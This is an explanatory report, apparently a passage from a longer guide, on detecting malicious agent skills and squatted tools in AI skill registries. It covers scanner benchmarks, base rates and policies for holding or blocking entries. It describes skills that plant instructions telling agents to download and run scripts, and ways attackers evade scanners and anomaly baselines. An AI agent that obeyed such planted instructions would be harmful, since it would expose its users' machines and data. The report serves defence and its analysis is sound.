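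A separate test of detection used 404 malicious and 502 honest skills. In that test, BIV flagged a skill if a language model judged it malicious or if the evidence of mismatches reached a high risk level.

| Method | Real malicious skills caught, out of 44 | Generated attacks caught, out of 360 | Honest skills wrongly flagged, out of 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules from Cisco's scanner | 17 | 123 | 91 |
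| One reading by a language model | 14 | 264 | 3 |
| BIV | 28 | 347 | 11 |

Overall, BIV caught 92.8% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the benign ones. But Wu and colleagues had generated most of the malicious skills themselves, using published methods. BIV caught only 64% of the 44 real ones. With other language models, that figure ranged from 55% to 86%, but the sample is too small to rank the models reliably.

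The comparison helped catch a real malicious skill that the language model classified as safe. The skill was described as a presentation editor and declared only file access, but one line of its code hid a program that gave an outsider control of the computer. BIV flagged it because its code had undeclared, high-risk capabilities.

A squatter can avoid such a mismatch by declaring what the fake tool needs. The fake code scanner SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 did this by advertising automatic fixes. BIV would probably also have missed the extra line in postmark-mcp, because it does not record where a tool sends data. It also cannot examine the code of a remote MCP server, because the registry never receives that code.

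### Snyk's audit of 3,984 skills

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) describes an audit by the security firm Snyk, which scanned all the skills available on ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh, 3,984 in total. Snyk promotes its own scanner, Agent Scan, in the report.

The scanners found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%. The team manually reviewed flagged skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious. If all 76 are among the 534, about one in seven skills with a critical issue was confirmed as malicious. Some of the others may have been written carelessly rather than with hostile intent.

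Every skill that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious had triggered the detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads. But they looked for malicious skills only among those the scanners had flagged, so this is not a 100% detection rate. They describe their approach as having a low false-positive rate but don't give a figure.

People tend to install popular skills, and the scanners found almost no critical issues in the top 100 on skills.sh. In its original post about the audit, Snyk (2026) told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people chose skills at random.

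### ClawHub's scanners rarely agree

After the malware campaigns of early 2026, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal rated benign, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It ran the scan in the background after publication and repeated it daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match any virus signature. It later added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for hidden instructions and other agentic risks.

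In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have an interest in both the marketplace and one of the scanners. A language model produced ClawHub's final verdict on each skill, using the scanners' results and other information about the skill. It classified 206 skills as malicious.

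| Scanner | What it mainly looks for | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware in the skill's files | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Fixed rules | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions and permissions | 48.71% | 6.8% |

All three scanners flagged only 0.69% of the skills. Of the skills flagged at least once, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners check for different risks, so a registry should not base its decision on any one of them alone. Their figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because no human checked the final verdicts. *Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement between scanners across skill marketplaces.

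*After the Party*, a university study, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which needed further review, a broader category than malicious skills.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
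| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 75% |

About 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged still needed review. This rate comes from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so it may not apply to the whole marketplace.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two led users to password-stealing software through a fake installation step, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. Another contained a file so large that some scanners may have skipped it. JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. A registry can close the file-size gap by refusing any file it cannot fully scan, which would also address the length limit that Saha and colleagues exploited.

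The remaining two skills were schemes to make money from their users. One steered people towards financial products through links that paid its author, and the other pooled agents' cryptocurrency to help its operator profit from a new token. A virus scanner is unlikely to recognise such schemes. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

### A harmless fake that passed the scanners

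In the test described earlier, the security firm AIR used a skill that sent agents to an outside page, which the firm later changed. The skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram.

Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those connected to skills.sh, passed the skill while its link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR's replacement page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script.

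In April 2026, the scanner Gen Agent Trust Hub mistakenly described AIR's web address as "the vendor's domain" in its public report *brand-landingpage* (2026) and treated the installation as standard setup. It rated the skill safe again on 2 May. Checking who controlled the address could have revealed that it did not belong to Google. To prevent setup instructions from being changed later, a registry could also require publishers to include them all in the skill's own files.

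AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The skill's script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted agents from these messages. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 27,500 installs, which is consistent with AIR's figure but doesn't confirm it, because some installs may be repeats and some agents may never have opened the page. AIR is launching its own managed skill marketplace, so it benefits if people distrust the existing ones.

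Three weeks before the report on AIR's test, Trail of Bits also bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. It pointed out that attackers can keep changing a skill until it passes. If they submit each attempt to the registry, the series of rejected versions is a warning sign. But Cisco publishes its scanner's code, so attackers can test against it on their own computers.

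### Warning signs in registry activity

Registry activity can reveal a squatter even when each tool looks harmless. In ClawHavoc, the clearest example, one account published 677 malicious packages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also report that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once.

The signals below are useful, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Attack it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
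|---|---|---|
| One publisher adds tools in many categories within hours | Multi-category squatting | A company moves its existing tools to the registry |
| A new name closely resembles a known one | Impersonation | A developer publishes a modified copy of an open-source tool |
| A dormant account publishes again | Account theft | A hobbyist returns to an old project |
| A new maintainer joins and soon publishes a release | Takeover of a trusted tool | The previous maintainer hands over the work |
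| An administrator widens an access policy just after registering a tool | An insider attack | The tool cannot work without new permissions |

Combining signals helps distinguish harmless returns from suspicious ones. A dormant account that returns with a small update from its usual release system is probably safe, but one that returns with a new email address, a new maintainer and tools in six unrelated categories deserves a closer look.

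The evidence for these signals comes from individual attacks. No published study reports how many malicious publishers the signals would catch in an agent registry, or how many honest ones they would flag. Research on npm and PyPI has mostly tested scanners that examine packages' contents. *After the Party* cites earlier research in which repository administrators wanted almost no false alarms and malware detectors raised too many.

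Koc and colleagues report the closest result for an agent registry. Of ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts, 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. Those 50 relied instead on the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. This suggests that information about a skill's background can add to what scanning finds. But Koc and colleagues don't report how much of that information concerned publisher behaviour, and no human checked whether the 50 verdicts were correct.

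### How to build a baseline

An anomaly detector needs a baseline, a description of normal activity. To build one for Norvale, the invoice-software company from the earlier examples, a registry could use the past six months of its audit log to find how often Norvale publishes, at what hours, from which release system and in which categories. The log might show one release every three weeks, always on a weekday and for an invoice tool. Five new tools in five categories on a Sunday night would then trigger an alert.

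A new publisher has no history, so the registry has to compare it with other new publishers. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 honest new accounts published in five or more categories on their first day. An alert at five categories would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to three would catch more squatters but also flag more honest newcomers.

The registry also has to remove known attacks from the data before it builds the baseline, because data mainly from ClawHavoc's busiest days could make mass publication of near-identical skills look normal.

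Anomaly-detection baselines can go out of date quickly in a growing marketplace. *After the Party* examined whether features such as download counts and file counts predicted which skills would stay listed on ClawHub. In the March data, skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June data they tended to have more. The study did not test predictions of malice, but it shows that a pattern can reverse in three months. A registry therefore needs to update its baseline regularly and check that attackers haven't slowly shifted it.

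### Patient attackers and trusted insiders

An attacker can stay within the baseline by publishing slowly. If an alert triggers when one account publishes in five categories in a day, the attacker could avoid it by publishing one fake a week for ten weeks, or by dividing the fakes among ten accounts. The registry can respond by counting categories over several months as well as a single day, and by linking accounts whose tools share a server address or nearly identical files.

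Even if the slow attack succeeds, the delay reduces the harm. Suppose each fake gets 200 calls a day. Ten fakes published together would get 140,000 calls in ten weeks. If the attacker instead published one at the start of each week, the total would be 77,000, or 45% less. The registry would also have more time to discover an early fake and investigate its publisher.

A trusted insider is harder to detect because administrators register tools and change policies as part of their job, so registering the fake SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 may not look unusual in the log. An administrator who knows the alert thresholds can stay below them or change them. A private registry may also have only two or three administrators, which is too few to usefully compare one administrator's activity with the others'.

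A fixed rule works better here than a statistical baseline. The registry can raise an alert whenever the same person registers a tool and widens its access policy, however often that happens. The alert should go to somebody outside the administrators' control. If the company adds only a few tools a month, that person can check every registration without needing a detector.

### Why most alerts are false

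A large public registry cannot examine every entry by hand, so the accuracy of its alerts matters much more than it would for a registry that can. In an invented example, a registry receives 1,000 registrations a day, 2 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of malicious entries and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. This volume is realistic, since ClawHub gained about 850 listings a day in March 2026, counting only those still visible in June.

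| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 20.0 | 21.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 978.0 | 978.2 |
| All registrations | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

The registry gets about 22 alerts a day, and only 1.8 of them, or 8%, are correct. The detector catches nearly all malicious entries and wrongly flags only 2% of honest ones, but there are so many honest entries that most alerts are still false. Statisticians call the share of malicious entries the base rate, and people often overlook its effect.

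The registry would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.18% to make half its alerts correct without catching fewer fakes. BIV's measured rate was 2.2%, so BIV would have to flag honest skills about one-twelfth as often as it did.

The real base rate is uncertain. ClawHub marked 0.3% of its skills as malicious, close to the hypothetical 0.2%. Snyk confirmed 1.9% of its sample as malicious, and *ClawdPwned* reports that 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (also 1.9%) were likely malicious. If 20 of the 1,000 daily registrations were malicious, the same detector would raise about 38 alerts, and 48% of them would be correct.

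The base rate of malicious registrations also rises during an attack. ClawHavoc added an average of 129 malicious skills a day over its busiest three days. If 129 of the 1,000 registrations in the example were malicious, 87% of the alerts would be correct. A registry could therefore justify stricter measures during a burst than on an ordinary day.

### When to hold, review or block an entry

If the registry in the example automatically blocked every flagged entry, it would reject about 20 honest tools a day, or 7,300 a year. Publishing flagged entries with a warning would avoid that, but users and agents could still install the 1.8 malicious ones. Holding flagged entries until a person has reviewed them makes more sense.

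If each review takes 15 minutes, 22 alerts require about five and a half hours of work a day, which one person could manage. Reviewing all 1,000 registrations would take 250 hours a day, which would require more than 30 people working eight-hour days. The registry should not release a held entry automatically when a deadline passes, because an attacker could wait for the deadline. For an update to an existing tool, the registry can hold the new version and keep the old one available.

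A second check can help the registry decide which entries to block immediately. Suppose the first check inspects the tool, the second examines how it was registered, and each has the same 90% detection and 2% false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent, the daily results are:

| Result | Malicious | Honest | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag the entry | 1.62 | 0.40 | Block it and allow an appeal |
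| One check flags the entry | 0.36 | 39.12 | Hold it for review |
| Neither check flags the entry | 0.02 | 958.48 | Publish it |

About 80% of the blocked entries would be malicious, and only about seven malicious entries a year (0.02 a day) would pass both checks. But reviewers would have to examine nearly 40 held entries a day, fewer than 1% of them malicious. Reviewers who almost always find nothing wrong may start approving entries without looking closely. The registry could slip known test cases into the queue to measure how many the reviewers miss.

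The checks achieve these results only if they fail for different reasons. Two scanners that examine only a skill's files could both miss a fake like AIR's, so the second would add little protection. A scanner and an activity monitor are less likely to share a weakness, although a patient attacker with a clean-looking tool could get past both.

Some evidence, such as an exact match with the hash of known malware, is strong enough to justify blocking a tool without a second check. An unusual publishing time or a returning account is much weaker evidence and should lead to a review at most.
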